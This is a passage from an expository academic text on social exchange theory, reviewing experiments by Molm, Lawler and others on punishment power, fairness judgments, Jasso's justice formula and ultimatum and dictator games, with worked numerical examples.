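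Lawler, Thye and Yoon tested the affect theory in 2008 with networks of three people. According to Bianchi, they measured how often people exchanged, how they felt about it, whether they saw the network as a unit and how attached they were to it. Direct exchange scored higher than generalized exchange on all four measures, contrary to Molm's ordering, but negotiated and reciprocal exchange did not differ significantly. So neither Lawler's group nor Molm's has found the stronger attachment in negotiated exchange that Lawler predicted.

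Bianchi traces the conflicting results to a difference in the networks. Molm's subjects could choose only one partner at a time for direct exchange, so choosing one person excluded another. Lawler's subjects could exchange directly with several people at once, so nobody had to go without a partner and their interests conflicted less. This would make direct exchange look better in Lawler's experiment than in Molm's. Molm's results are therefore the better guide to the line A–B–C, where B's power depends on exclusion.

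In 2011, Kuwabara tried to reconcile the two positions by asking when negotiation binds people. He ran two laboratory experiments that varied the negotiators' task. As Bianchi reports, people felt part of a relation with their partner only when negotiation was presented as a cooperative task. When they had to divide a fixed sum, or when one of them had to trust the other, they were more likely to see the exchange as a conflict. Even cooperative negotiation produced cohesion but not trust.

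In most network experiments, participants negotiate over a fixed pool of points. According to Kuwabara's results, this kind of negotiation is the least likely to create attachment, so the experiments may underestimate how much restraint bargaining partners show outside the laboratory. A wholesaler and a farmer, for example, can discuss delivery dates and apple varieties as well as price, and may find terms that benefit both. But if such talks create no trust, the wholesaler still has to worry about receiving rotten apples.

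Negotiation can produce trust if agreements are not binding. In 2009, Molm, Schaefer and Collett let negotiators break their agreements and, in a separate variation, let people in reciprocal exchange communicate. Bianchi reports that negotiation produced trust when agreements could be broken, but this trust was fragile and based more on what people had learned about their partner than on feeling. It was also less resilient than trust from reciprocal exchange. Risk thus explains part of the difference between the two forms of exchange, but apparently not all of it.

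### Combining the two forms

Real partners often combine negotiated and reciprocal exchange. The wholesaler may bargain with a farmer over the price every autumn and lend the farmer a truck in spring. Organizational researchers call such relations embedded, and Melamed, Whitham and Molm (2012), in *Forms of Exchange and Integrative Bonds*, analyze them as combinations of the two forms. The 2006 article had already suggested making negotiations less hostile by embedding them in reciprocal relations or bringing in a mediator.

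Molm, Melamed and Whitham (2013), in *Behavioral Consequences of Embeddedness*, then asked how this affects behavior. They predicted that people would commit more strongly to negotiating partners with whom they also exchange reciprocally, and that differences in structural power would lead to less inequality between them. In their account, reciprocal exchange contributes trust and solidarity, and negotiation contributes a cooperative task. This draws on Lawler's argument as well as Molm's, since joint bargaining can bring people together once they trust each other. A laboratory experiment substantially supported both predictions.

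Of all the work on negotiated and reciprocal exchange, this result bears most directly on restraint, because it concerns how people divide profits as well as how they feel. But attachment isn't the only possible explanation for it. Suppose A and B bargain over 24 points in every round, and A also does B a favor in every round as long as B takes no more than 16 points. If the favor is worth 8 points to B, B earns 24 per round by taking 16, but only 23 by taking 23 and losing the favor. A payoff-maximizing B would settle for 16 whenever the favor is worth more than 7 points, regardless of its feelings about A.

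An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by announcing that the favors will end while the bargaining continues. B would immediately start demanding 23 points if protecting the favors had been the only reason to ask for less. If B still asked for less, trust or affection for A would be the more likely reason.

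## Molm's experiments on punishment and fear of retaliation

A partner can withhold a benefit by no longer doing favors, and some partners can also inflict a loss. A farmer who feels cheated can tell every shop in town that the wholesaler's apples have worms, which hurts the wholesaler even if another farmer has plenty of apples to sell. Reward power is the capacity to give or withhold benefits, and punishment power is the capacity to impose losses. If A has punishment power, B may take less than the structure allows for fear of retaliation.

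Molm studied punishment for ten years and described the results in her 1997 book *Coercive Power in Social Exchange*. Her subjects rarely punished each other, whatever their position, even when punishment could have increased their gains. This counts against the idea that fear of retaliation restrains strong actors, because they seem to have had little to fear.

### Why exchange theorists had left punishment out

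Molm (1997) explains in the book's chapter *Punishment and coercion* that most classical theorists counted only the costs people incur through their own exchanges. George Homans and Peter Blau excluded punishment explicitly, and Emerson did so implicitly. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley included it because they wanted their theory to cover every kind of interdependence between two people.

The omission matters because having alternatives does not protect an actor from punishment. Suppose that in the line A–B–C, A and C each offer B 12 points. If A withdraws its offer, B trades with C and loses nothing. But if A takes 10 points from B, B ends the round with 2, even after trading with C. *Power Processes in Bargaining* (Lawler, 1992) distinguishes opportunity costs, which are forgone benefits, from retaliation costs, which can include damage to resources that nobody is negotiating about.

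### How the experiments worked

In Molm's experiments, undergraduates sat alone in small rooms and used computers to add small amounts of money to other students' earnings or subtract from them. Molm (1997), in *An experimental setting for studying power in exchange relations*, acknowledges how little this resembles power in a family or between countries. She argues that the artificiality is an advantage because her aim was to build and test a theory rather than to describe any particular natural setting.

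The chapter *A theory of coercion in social exchange* limits the theory to negatively connected networks in which partners can both reward and punish each other and do not bargain. People also cannot change the network or avoid what a partner does to them. A victim of punishment therefore cannot leave, as a wholesaler might by moving to another town, but can still retaliate or stop rewarding the partner.

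Molm's first five experiments, described in *The early research*, compared equivalent structures of reward and punishment power. They found that punishment power had only weak effects on exchange. Suppose that A depends on B for rewards but can take 12 points from B, while B can take only 2 from A. If the two kinds of power were interchangeable, A's advantage in punishment should make up for its disadvantage in rewards. Molm spent the rest of the project building a theory to explain why punishment power had such weak effects. In some experiments, she replaced partners with computer programs so that she could control how they used their power.

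### Why reward power needs no intention

Molm (1997), in *The structural determination of power use*, argues that Emerson's assumption that people with a structural advantage will use it is true only of reward power. As in the bidding example, B puts A under pressure just by dealing with C, even if B is not thinking about A. With punishment power, A may be able to take 12 points from B, but nothing happens until A decides to do it.

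Punishment is also useful only if A notices when B fails to give, punishes that failure and stops once B gives again. Molm (1997), in *Dependence and risk*, points out that this takes more information, skill and attention than using reward power by accident. Punishing clumsily would produce poor results, but that does not explain why people punished so seldom.

An experiment supported the idea that reward power and punishment power differ in their effects because people come to use them differently. Molm created conditions in which an advantage in either kind of power led people to use it without having to adopt a strategy. The two kinds then had equal effects on the distribution of exchange. An invented example shows how a structure could do this with punishment. Suppose everyone must take 12 points from one of two partners in each round. B can spare A only by taking from C, so A and C will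 compete to be spared. B can profit from their competition without wanting to harm either of them.

The result suggests that punishment power is weak because people do not use it, rather than because they respond less to losses than to gains. Molm (1997), in *Conclusions and implications*, adds that those who do punish are trying to make a partner reward them, and do so when rewards are hard to get. In the line A–B–C, this describes A and C much better than B.

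### What A can expect to gain from punishing B

Suppose ten rounds remain and B gives A 12 points in every second round, an average of 6 per round. If A punishes B for the missed rounds, there is a 40 percent chance that B will start giving in every round, which would bring A 60 more points over the ten rounds. Suppose also, for simplicity, that punishing B does not directly reduce A's points.

If B can neither retaliate nor withdraw, a failed punishment leaves A where it was. The expected gain is 0.4 × 60, or 24 points. If a failure costs A a loss of L points, the expected gain is

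0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × L

The table shows how this changes with B's response, for an A who cares only about the average payoff and for an A who minds a loss twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain.

| B's response if the punishment fails | A's loss | Expected gain | Expected gain if losses count double | Chance of success needed for a payoff-maximizing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B carries on as before | 0 | +24 | +24 | above 0% |
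| B takes 12 points from A in three rounds | 36 | +2.4 | −19.2 | 37.5% |
| B gives A nothing more | 60 | −12 | −48 | 50% |
| B does both | 96 | −33.6 | −91.2 | 61.5% |

The chance of retaliation removes nine tenths of A's expected gain from punishing B. A should still punish if A only wants to maximize expected payoff, but not if A dislikes losses. Withdrawal by B is worse for A than retaliation in this example, because A loses B's gifts for the rest of the session. Punishment therefore becomes more attractive when an experimenter rules out retaliation, but A may still hold back for fear that B will stop giving.

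The losses also come before the gains. If B gives in only after a third punishment and retaliates after each of the first two, A will have lost 24 points before gaining anything. Many people would conclude by then that punishment does not work. This would explain Molm's observation that punishment always declined before it had any chance to influence the partner.

### Dependence gives A a reason to punish and a reason not to

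A cares about B's missed gifts because it has nowhere else to get the points, which is also why A would lose so much if B withdrew. If another partner would give A 4 points per round when B gave nothing, A would lose only 2 points per round from B's withdrawal, or 20 over ten rounds. The expected gain from punishing would then be 24 − 12, or +12 points instead of −12. If A could get 12 points per round elsewhere, it would have little reason to fear B and no reason to punish B.

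The people who most need more from a partner are often in the worst position to punish that partner. Molm (1997) reports in *The effects of coercion* that people at a disadvantage in rewards seldom used punishment, even when they had the power to coerce more from their partners.

A's disadvantage in rewards may also weaken its threat to punish. If B knows that A needs B's gifts, B may expect A to stop punishing after one attempt. B can then wait out the punishment, which lowers A's chance of success and gives A another reason not to start. Both could be calculating correctly, so A's restraint need not come from timidity.

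### Fear of loss

Molm also drew on theories of choice to explain why people might avoid punishing even when the odds are in their favor. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It discourages punishment in the second row of the table, where A can be confident of what it now receives from B, but the additional gifts are only a possibility.

The best evidence that fear of retaliation matters comes from an experiment in which Molm removed the risk of it. People then used punishment more, and it became more effective. Because Molm controlled the risk, the increase in use is hard to attribute to some subjects being more timid than others.

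The reason punishment became more effective is less clear. Molm's theory holds that people who punish more often have more chances to change a partner's behavior. But a partner who can't retaliate also has one less way to resist, and may give in sooner to the same number of punishments. An experimenter could separate these effects by using a program that punishes at a fixed rate and letting subjects retaliate in only one of two conditions.

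The increase does not show that the original fear was excessive. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, note that in many two-player games, people who pay to punish finish with less than those who don't. This has led researchers to doubt that punishment promotes cooperation, especially when the punished player can retaliate. In such games, choosing not to punish can be sensible.

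People can be much less reluctant to punish when they alone hold the power to do so. Hoeft and Mill gave this power to one member of a group in a public-goods game, in which members contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Many of these punishers used their position for personal gain, and the amount of such abuse was high in every condition. This game differs in many ways from exchange between partners, so the contrast with Molm's subjects is only suggestive. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that a general dislike of harming others explains all of her subjects' restraint.

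### The belief that punishment is unjust

People may also think that punishing a partner is wrong, or expect the partner to think so. Molm treats fairness as a separate constraint in the chapter *Injustice and risk*. She notes that judgments of justice are based on social norms but can be biased by, for example, loss aversion. If A takes 12 points from B, B may resent it more than if A fails to give 12 points, although either way B ends up 12 points short of what it expected.

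Molm and two co-workers tested this by having subjects exchange with programmed partners that used different strategies. Some partners reciprocated the subject's behavior. Others withheld rewards or punished the subject to gain an advantage. Subjects judged both of the latter strategies less fair than reciprocity, and punishment less fair than an equally one-sided use of rewards.

Subjects also resisted punishment more than the withholding of rewards but, contrary to the prediction, did not retaliate more. Over time, the practical effects of the strategies tended to outweigh the subjects' reactions to injustice. People who refrain from punishing because they expect an outraged partner to strike back may be overestimating that risk.

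Even a small effect on resistance could change A's decision. In the example with retaliation alone, a payoff-maximizing A should punish only if the chance of success is above 37.5 percent. If B's sense of injustice lowers that chance from 40 to 35 percent, A should no longer punish. A might then refrain without having any moral objection, so low rates of punishment do not show how many people think punishment is wrong.

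The subjects who made these judgments were in networks with equal power, so the judgments may not apply to a weak partner who punishes a strong one. A weak partner who has given for ten rounds and received little may seem to have a good reason to punish, while the strong partner would have a harder time justifying the same act. Consistency may also matter, because the victim can see what the punishment is for when it is consistent.

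### What happened when partners punished consistently

The classical theorists expected punishment to cause hostility and make rewarding exchange less frequent. Molm expected the opposite, at least for punishment that reliably followed a failure to give. If people dislike losses enough to avoid punishing, the same dislike should make them respond when a partner punishes them.

To test this, she programmed partners to punish human subjects at different rates for not giving rewards. The subjects had the advantage in rewards, so they were in B's position. When the programs punished more often, the subjects gave more, without retaliating more or thinking worse of their partner. Strong, consistent punishment produced the most giving and the least negative feeling.

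A calculation helps explain why consistency matters. Suppose B gains 4 points whenever it gives to C instead of A, and each punishment takes 10 points from B. If A punishes one missed gift in four, B loses an average of 2.5 points per missed gift, so it still gains by withholding. Over 20 rounds, A would punish five times and receive no gifts. If A punishes every missed gift, B has a net loss of 6 points each time it withholds. If B learns this after three punishments, A would receive gifts in the other 17 rounds and would have punished three times instead of five.

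Consistent punishment also makes the rule easier for B to learn. An occasional punishment may look like spite or an accident, but B can see how to avoid punishment that follows every missed gift and never follows a gift. This could explain why subjects felt least negative toward partners who punished strongly and consistently. Another possible reason is that these subjects soon started giving and so suffered few punishments.

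Other experiments suggest that people need to know the rule in advance. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a gift-exchange game, in which one side gives and the other can return the favor. Punishment increased cooperation only when it was powerful and the punisher had publicly committed to it beforehand. The researchers attribute the increase to strong incentives rather than a desire to reciprocate. The option to punish also often reduced the players' total benefits, net of the losses from punishment, so A may gain less than B loses.

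A program follows its rule without anger or fear. To get the same result, most people in A's position would have to keep punishing through the first losses, which Molm's subjects rarely did. Her experiment shows how well consistent punishment can work against a strong partner, but it gives less evidence of how people in weak positions will use the option.

### Whether fear of punishment restrains the strong

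Two kinds of behavior can look like restraint out of fear. B may avoid punishing A because A could retaliate, or B may give A a larger share because A could punish B for taking too much.

Molm's experiments are good evidence that people in strong positions avoid punishing, since punishment rates were low in every position. But someone with B's advantage usually loses very little by not punishing. In the bidding example, B's share reaches 23 of 24 points without any threats, so coercion could add at most one point.

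B gives up more by avoiding coercion when its partners are harder to exploit. In the earlier example of reciprocal exchange, strict partners gave to B only after B had given to them, so B received 12 points per round after the first. If B could frighten both into giving every time, it would receive 24, so by holding back it gives up half of what it could get. B might hold back because of fear of retaliation, a sense of injustice or satisfaction with the 12 points.

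The evidence that B shares more because A could punish is much weaker. Giving partners more punishment power had weak effects on the exchange. Punishment was rare, which could in principle mean that the threat alone made strong actors give, but then more punishment power should have changed the exchange substantially. Molm also observed punishment fading away before it could have influenced anyone, so subjects seem to have stopped punishing without getting what they wanted.

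In Molm's experiment with programmed partners, frequent punishment made advantaged people share more, especially when it was also severe. Human partners in a weak position seldom punished that way. The claim that fear of retaliation restrains advantaged people is therefore plausible when the weaker partner has a reputation for punishing every slight, but it has little support when the advantaged person merely knows that the partner could punish.

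Some strong subjects may still have been more generous at the start, before they noticed how rarely anyone punished. An experimenter could look for this by comparing how much B gives before A first punishes in networks where A can take a lot from B and those where A can take almost nothing. Averages over a whole session would hide an early effect that disappeared as B learned.

Lawler's research on bargaining gives the mere capacity to punish a larger role. His theory of bilateral deterrence predicts that when both sides can do each other great harm, each fears retaliation more and expects an attack less, so both attack less often. The rival conflict spiral theory predicts that greater capacity tempts both sides to attack. *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (Lawler, Ford and Blegen 1988) tested the two theories against each other. In such experiments, bargainers represented opposing groups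 and could destroy up to a set share of the other side's resources, such as 10 or 90 percent. By 1992, Lawler thought the evidence better supported deterrence theory.

*Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* also counts the 1988 experiment and Molm's book among the laboratory studies in which having or using the capacity to coerce deterred aggression, though it describes the wider evidence as divided. Molm's subjects and Lawler's may therefore have refrained from punishing for similar reasons.

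Lawler's theory predicts more attacks from both sides when their capacity to punish is unequal. The stronger side has less to fear from retaliation, and the weaker side expects an attack and may strike first. Molm found low rates of punishment in all positions, which fits this prediction poorly. One possible reason is that her subjects exchanged gifts without bargaining, while Lawler's were advancing their own group's interests in an open conflict. Molm's subjects risked losing a partner's future gifts if they attacked, so they may have had more reason to hold back than Lawler's bargainers did.

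Even where deterrence works, it prevents attacks but not necessarily unequal terms. Lawler measured how often bargainers damaged each other's resources. A and B can leave each other's resources alone in every round while B takes 20 of the 24 points. If B can retaliate, A may accept those terms rather than risk a fight, so mutual fear protects B's advantage. To make B share more, A has to tie the threat to how the points are divided, and B has to believe that A will carry it out even if doing so hurts A too. Without any separate power to punish, A can still make the milder threat of refusing an unfair offer, though A would also lose their own share.

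## How advantaged actors judge their own gains

A threat restrains B only while A can carry it out, but even without threats, B's view of its own gains may affect how it uses power. A wholesaler who buys apples for very little from a farmer with no other customer may feel uneasy about the price, or may credit it to good bargaining. Unease should reduce power use, while pride should increase it, and there is some evidence for both effects.

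### Feedback about one's own fairness

Savage, Stets and colleagues (2016), in *Identity and Power use in Exchange Networks*, treated fairness as part of how people see themselves. Stets, Burke and Savage (2018), in *Exchange, Identity Verification, and Social Bonds*, call this the fairness identity. Identity theory, the branch of social psychology behind this work, likens people to thermostats. People compare how others seem to see them with their own standard for who they are, and act to close any gap.

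In the 2016 experiment, subjects negotiated in exchange networks and received manipulated feedback that they were more or less fair than they thought. Terms became more equal when subjects were told they were less fair, and less equal when they were told they were fairer.

The effect of favorable feedback is more surprising, because a simple fairness norm gives an actor no reason to exploit a partner after a compliment. Suppose B rates its own fairness at 7 out of 10, has been taking 17 of the 24 points, and raises or lowers its demand by one point for each point that others rate it above or below 7. If others rate B at 4, B takes 14 points, and the index of power use falls from 45 to 18 percent. If they rate B at 9, B takes 19 points and the index rises to 64 percent, although the network has not changed.

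Some of this pattern could also appear if B had no fairness identity. A payoff-maximizing B who hears that its partners find it unfair may expect them to start refusing, and ask for less as a precaution. If they find it very fair, they would probably have accepted worse terms, so B can ask for more. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by giving the same partner rating of 7 to people who rate their own fairness differently. According to identity theory, those who rate themselves at 9 should become more generous and those who rate themselves at 5 should become greedier. If B is only drawing conclusions about its partners, its self-rating should make no difference.

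Savage and colleagues also report that when high-power actors thought their high-power exchange partners saw them as more or less fair than they saw themselves, inequality again changed in a way that counteracted the mismatch. The actors' beliefs about what others thought of them, rather than the feedback itself, caused this change.

The result concerns strong actors' beliefs about other strong actors. The two people in the middle of a four-person line could have such a relation, but B in the line A–B–C has only weak partners. The result therefore does not show that B takes less because A thinks badly of it. A wholesaler, for example, may care a great deal about its reputation among other wholesalers and very little about what the farmers think.

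### Fair people bargaining with equals

The same research group also studied networks in which nobody had a structural advantage. *Identity, Exchange Networks, and the Emergence of Inequality* (Stets, Savage and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments, one with 216 people in 54 squares and the other with 162 people in 54 triangles. The researchers varied how fair the members considered themselves and whether other people's views confirmed this.

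Profits were more equal between partners whose identities others had confirmed, especially in triangles. This fits the thermostat account, since people whose self-image is secure have no gap to close. Profits were also more equal in triangles than in squares. Each trade in a triangle leaves one person out, and anyone who asks for too much risks being that person, so competition can keep the terms equal even without confirmed identities.

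Pairs of people who considered themselves very fair were more likely to reach agreements that left some of the available value unused. For example, two people might settle for 10 points each because the split is even, when another deal would have given them 13 and 11. The effect was stronger in square networks and when people's view of their own fairness differed from how others saw them. Stets and colleagues suggest that being left out helps people in triangle networks learn to find better deals. A fairness identity can therefore reduce both partners' profits, so the weak actor does not always gain when the strong one earns little.

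### A formula for feeling overpaid

Identity theory explains why people respond to a mismatch, but not how unfair a particular division will seem. For this, the sociologist Guillermina Jasso proposed a formula. Jasso (1978), in *On the Justice of Earnings*, derived it from survey data on how people judged earnings and offered it as a candidate for a universal law. In its later form, the justice evaluation J is

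J = θ ln(A / C)

In the formula, A is the actual reward (not the person A in the line), C is the reward the observer considers just, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sign of θ is positive for things people want and negative for things they want to avoid, such as prison sentences. Its size reflects how strongly the observer expresses a judgment. When θ is 1, J is zero for a just reward, positive for too much and negative for too little.

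If the just reward is 12 points, someone who gets 16 has an evaluation of ln(16/12), or about +0.29, while someone who gets 8 has an evaluation of about −0.41. Both are 4 points from the just reward, but the person who is 4 short feels it more, which Jasso (2007), in *Studying Justice*, calls deficiency aversion. Someone would need to get 18 points to feel as over-rewarded as someone with 8 feels under-rewarded.

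The table applies the formula to divisions of 24 points, assuming that both people consider 12 just.

| B's share | Partner's share | B's view of its own share | Partner's view of their own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 10 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| 16 | 8 | +0.29 | −0.41 |
| 20 | 4 | +0.51 | −1.10 |
| 23 | 1 | +0.65 | −2.48 |

At the limit of 23 points, the partner's sense of injustice is nearly four times as strong as B's. This agrees with Cook and Hegtvedt's finding that disadvantaged people judge unequal profits more harshly.

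B's discomfort also grows more slowly as its share rises. Going from 12 to 13 points adds 0.08 to B's evaluation, while going from 22 to 23 adds only 0.04. That later step takes the partner from 2 points to 1 and makes the partner's evaluation worse by 0.69. If B's restraint depended on how over-rewarded it felt, B would hesitate most over the first unequal trade and less over each further point. Since bidding raises B's share one point at a time, B might reach 20 without feeling that any step was outrageous.

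Jasso notes that an observer can evaluate someone else's reward as well as their own. B sees a moderate excess if it looks only at its own 23 points, but a serious injustice if it looks at its partner's single point. Its evaluation of that point is −2.48, the same as the partner's. B can make this evaluation only if it knows what the partner earns. The formula therefore gives a reason why visible profits should restrain powerful actors, beyond letting them know that the division is unequal.

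The formula describes B's judgment of unfairness but not how much B would give up to correct it. Economists' models of inequity aversion include that tradeoff by subtracting the discomfort from the payoff. Some people's judgments may follow a different curve, and Jasso has tried other forms of the formula. The argument here depends mainly on people feeling a shortage more strongly than an equal excess.

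### When the standard moves

The formula predicts restraint if B thinks 12 points is just, as assumed so far. If B comes to think that it deserves more, the same formula predicts that B will press its advantage. Swapping the actual and the just reward changes only the sign of the evaluation, so if B evaluates 16 points at +0.29 when it thinks 12 is just, it will evaluate an even split of 12 at −0.29 once it thinks 16 is just. B will then resent the even split about as much as it once felt overpaid.

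Equity leaves room for this because people can disagree about what counts as a contribution. The experimenter provides the pool and both sides have to agree before either gets anything, so it seems natural to treat their contributions as equal. But B might count its bargaining skill, or the trouble of dealing with two partners, as contributions. If B thinks it contributes twice as much as A, an equitable split is 16 to 8. If B thinks it contributes three times as much, the split is 18 to 6, and 23 points feel like only +0.25.

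How B judges its earnings also depends on whether it considers each trade or the whole session. In the line A–B–C, even splits still give B twice as much as either partner over a session. For all three to earn the same, B would have to take only 8 points per trade and give the partner 16. If B considers itself perfectly fair for splitting every trade evenly, it takes 12 points per trade, 50% more than it would if all three earned the same over the session.

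The standard might move in B's favor through legitimation, the process by which people come to accept an unequal arrangement as proper. Della Fave's theory, in *Toward an Explication of the Legitimation Process*, starts from self-evaluation and holds that people judge their own worth partly by what they have. According to Sutphin's (2007) summary in *The Role of Self-Evaluations in Legitimizing Social Inequality*, people form a view of themselves that matches the resources their position brings them, and then both the advantaged and the disadvantaged consider their rewards fair. B would then think 20 points was about right for somebody like B, and A might agree.

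An early bargaining experiment, Stolte's (1978) *Positional power and interpersonal evaluation in bargaining networks*, supports part of this sequence. Stolte varied how central each person's position in the network was. People in central positions reported feeling more pleasant and more exhilarated than people in peripheral positions did. They also rated the peripheral people as lower in status than the peripheral people rated them. Because Stolte controlled the positions, greater initial confidence among the central people is unlikely to explain these differences.

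Central people also rated peripheral people as more pleasant than peripheral people rated central people. So B may like A while looking down on A. This is a problem for explanations of restraint that rely on liking, because a B who finds A pleasant but of lower status may see nothing wrong with A getting less.

Stolte described the resulting hierarchies as pre-normative, meaning they form before people have rules about who deserves what. A person can also feel exhilarated without feeling entitled to 20 points. The experiment supports the claim that a strong position changes how people see themselves and their partners, but it is weaker evidence that the position changes the reward they consider just.

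Kawashima's *What Counts as Work?* provides evidence from outside the laboratory that the standard for a just reward can change. In a survey of 530 employees, praise and recognition at work raised the rewards people expected instead of making up for low pay. If praise raises what an employee considers just from 12 to 14, a wage of 12 no longer feels fair and scores −0.15. Expected pay is not quite just pay, and employees who are praised a lot may also do better work, so the survey does not establish what happens to a B whose advantage comes from the network.

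Status from outside the network may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Thye and colleagues, African-American women who bargained with white men were satisfied with unequal terms. The researchers explained this partly by common beliefs about who earns more, which would also give the men a reason to regard their larger share as fitting. But the men's advantage did not come from the network, so the experiment cannot show whether people also regard a larger share as fitting when it comes from structural power.

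### Satisfied and guilty at the same time

People who do well may still notice that others are doing badly. Hegtvedt and Killian (1999), in *Fairness and emotions*, asked subjects in a computerized experiment about their negotiations over how to divide a group's pay. The higher subjects' final pay, the fairer they thought the outcome was to themselves and the less fair they thought it was to others.

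Subjects who thought the outcome was fair to themselves were more satisfied with their pay and had fewer negative feelings about it, but they also felt more guilt. Subjects who thought it was fair to others felt less guilt. A single question about whether the outcome was fair would have missed this difference. High pay went together with satisfaction and with two sources of guilt, which counts against the strongest version of the self-evaluation theory, in which advantaged people come to see the whole arrangement as fair.

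Subjects' opinion of the procedure mattered separately. Those who thought it fair felt better about the negotiation and less depressed about the outcome. Their opinion depended on how far the initial proposals for dividing the pay conflicted. A weak partner who expects little is likely to open with a proposal close to what the other wants, so the talks may seem fair even when the result is lopsided. This is consistent with Molm's finding that open conflict makes a bargaining partner look less fair.

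This evidence is limited because Hegtvedt and Killian measured feelings of guilt by questionnaire. A guilty B may take less next time or take the same amount anyway. If B wants the points more than B wants to avoid guilt, A doesn't benefit from B's guilt.

Stets and Osborn (2008), in *Injustice and emotions using identity theory*, found that people reacted positively to being overpaid at first but more negatively later. They suggest that people initially enjoy a flattering result, but later care more about whether results match how they see themselves. If people had simply got used to being overpaid and raised their standard to match, their reactions should have moved toward neutral rather than become more negative.

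The overpaid people in that study received their outcomes from somebody else, so it was hard for them to take the credit. B in an exchange network has made the offers and won the concessions itself. B might therefore become more comfortable with 20 points over the session, while somebody who was given 20 points would become less comfortable. Positive emotions also weakened the effect of repeated injustice in the study, and people in strong positions feel plenty of positive emotion, according to Stolte's evidence.

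### Telling restraint from license

B is most likely to hold back out of fairness when both sides have plainly contributed the same and B can see how little its partner gets. When B believes it has earned its gains, it is most likely to consider them fair. The usual laboratory setting should favor restraint, because positions are assigned at random and neither side produced the pool.

Lewis and Willer's prosocials, who could see all the offers, averaged 25 of 37 points at the center of a strong-power network. If half the pool is the just reward, they would evaluate their own share at about +0.30, and the proselfs would evaluate theirs at about +0.40. We can't tell from their profits alone whether the prosocials tolerated being somewhat overpaid or had stopped regarding half as just.

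Jasso's formula offers a way to find out. People may be reluctant to admit that they think they deserve more than half, so she recommends inferring the just reward instead of asking for it. An experimenter can have a subject rate several hypothetical rewards and work out which one would get a rating of zero. Suppose a subject in position B rates 10 points at −2 and 20 points at +1.5. The slope θ is 3.5 / ln 2, or about 5, and the just reward is

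C = 20 × e^(−1.5/5)

which is about 15 points. In practice, subjects should rate more than two amounts, since any two ratings fit the formula exactly. If the same subject's ratings implied 12 points before the bargaining began, the position or the bargaining has moved the standard by 3 points.

The two views predict different results, so an experiment could test them. The experimenter could assign the strong position, B, by an open lottery in some groups and by an apparent test of skill in others, and vary whether B sees the partner's profit. Computer programs should play A and C and make the same offers in every group, because in the 1978 experiment both sides learned of the inequality and both changed their demands.

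| Position B assigned by | B sees only its own profit | B sees both profits |
|---|---|---|
| Open lottery | Little restraint, just reward unclear | B demands less, just reward stays near 12 |
| Apparent test of skill | Little restraint, just reward may rise | B demands as much as before or more, just reward rises |

If the reward that advantaged actors consider just also rose when a lottery assigned their positions, having the advantage would be enough to make them feel entitled to it. Self-evaluation theory predicts this. Concern for fairness would then no longer restrain strong actors, even when they know they owe their position to luck.

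People who pass a test might also demand more because they feel confident. To rule this out, the experimenter could let B return some of its points after the last round, when confidence in bargaining no longer matters. If B thinks it has earned its profit, it should return less after the test than after the lottery.

The return would have to be private, because B might hand back points in front of A to protect its own position. *The Legitimacy of Power in Status-Differentiated Groups* (2022) describes an experiment built on the prediction that powerful people who negotiate for the good of the group keep their legitimacy better than those who negotiate selfishly. If that is right, even a payoff-maximizing B would hand back 5 points in front of A whenever the legitimacy it kept was worth more than 5 points.

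## Ultimatum games and bargaining in networks

A person in position B who hands points back in front of A may be generous or protecting their position. Economists try to tell these motives apart with games that strangers play once, so nobody can earn goodwill for later. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. Both get the proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses.

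A responder who cares only about money accepts any amount above zero, and a proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. If they divide 24 points, the predicted split is 23 for the proposer and 1 for the responder, the same as in the line A–B–C. Actual splits are far from this prediction in the ultimatum game but quite close to it in markets with several bidders, and economists have tried to explain both results by assuming the same preferences.

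### Offers, refusals and gifts

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 proposers divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 percent and seven proposers offered exactly half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half, but responders refused 5 of the 21 offers, even though this meant giving up the money they had been offered.

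Later experiments gave more even results. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from studies in several countries. About 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Responders often refused low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they refused.

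An offer of 40 percent in the ultimatum game may come from generosity or from fear of a refusal. The dictator game removes the fear, because the other person has to take whatever the proposer gives. Forsythe and three co-workers studied both games in a paper published in 1994. In the ultimatum game, 82 percent of their proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent, and none offered less than 20 percent. In the dictator game, only about 20 percent gave half, about 20 percent gave nothing, and the rest gave something in between. Fear of refusal therefore explains a good part of what proposers offer, but not all of it, since most dictators gave away money they could have kept.

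The proportions vary widely between studies. In a dictator experiment by Andreoni and Miller, which Fehr and Schmidt also cite, about 40 percent gave nothing and about 40 percent gave half. Depending on which study is more typical, between a fifth and two fifths of people would split evenly with a stranger who cannot reject the offer.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people care about two things: their own payoff and how it compares with other people's. For two people, a person who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

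U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Only one term applies at a time, because nobody is both ahead of and behind the same person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. A payoff-maximizing agent has α = β = 0.

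Giving a partner one point reduces the giver's total by one point and their lead over the partner by two. At β = 0.5, the smaller lead exactly makes up for the lost point. Someone with a higher β keeps giving until the split is even, and someone with a lower β gives nothing unless there is another reason to.

The smallest offer a responder accepts depends only on α. Take a pool of 1 and an offer s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts if

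s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the responder rejects any share below one third, or 8 of 24 points. At 8 points the responder is 8 points behind, and the discomfort exactly cancels the gain. This limit rises with α but never reaches one half, so under this theory everyone accepts an even split.

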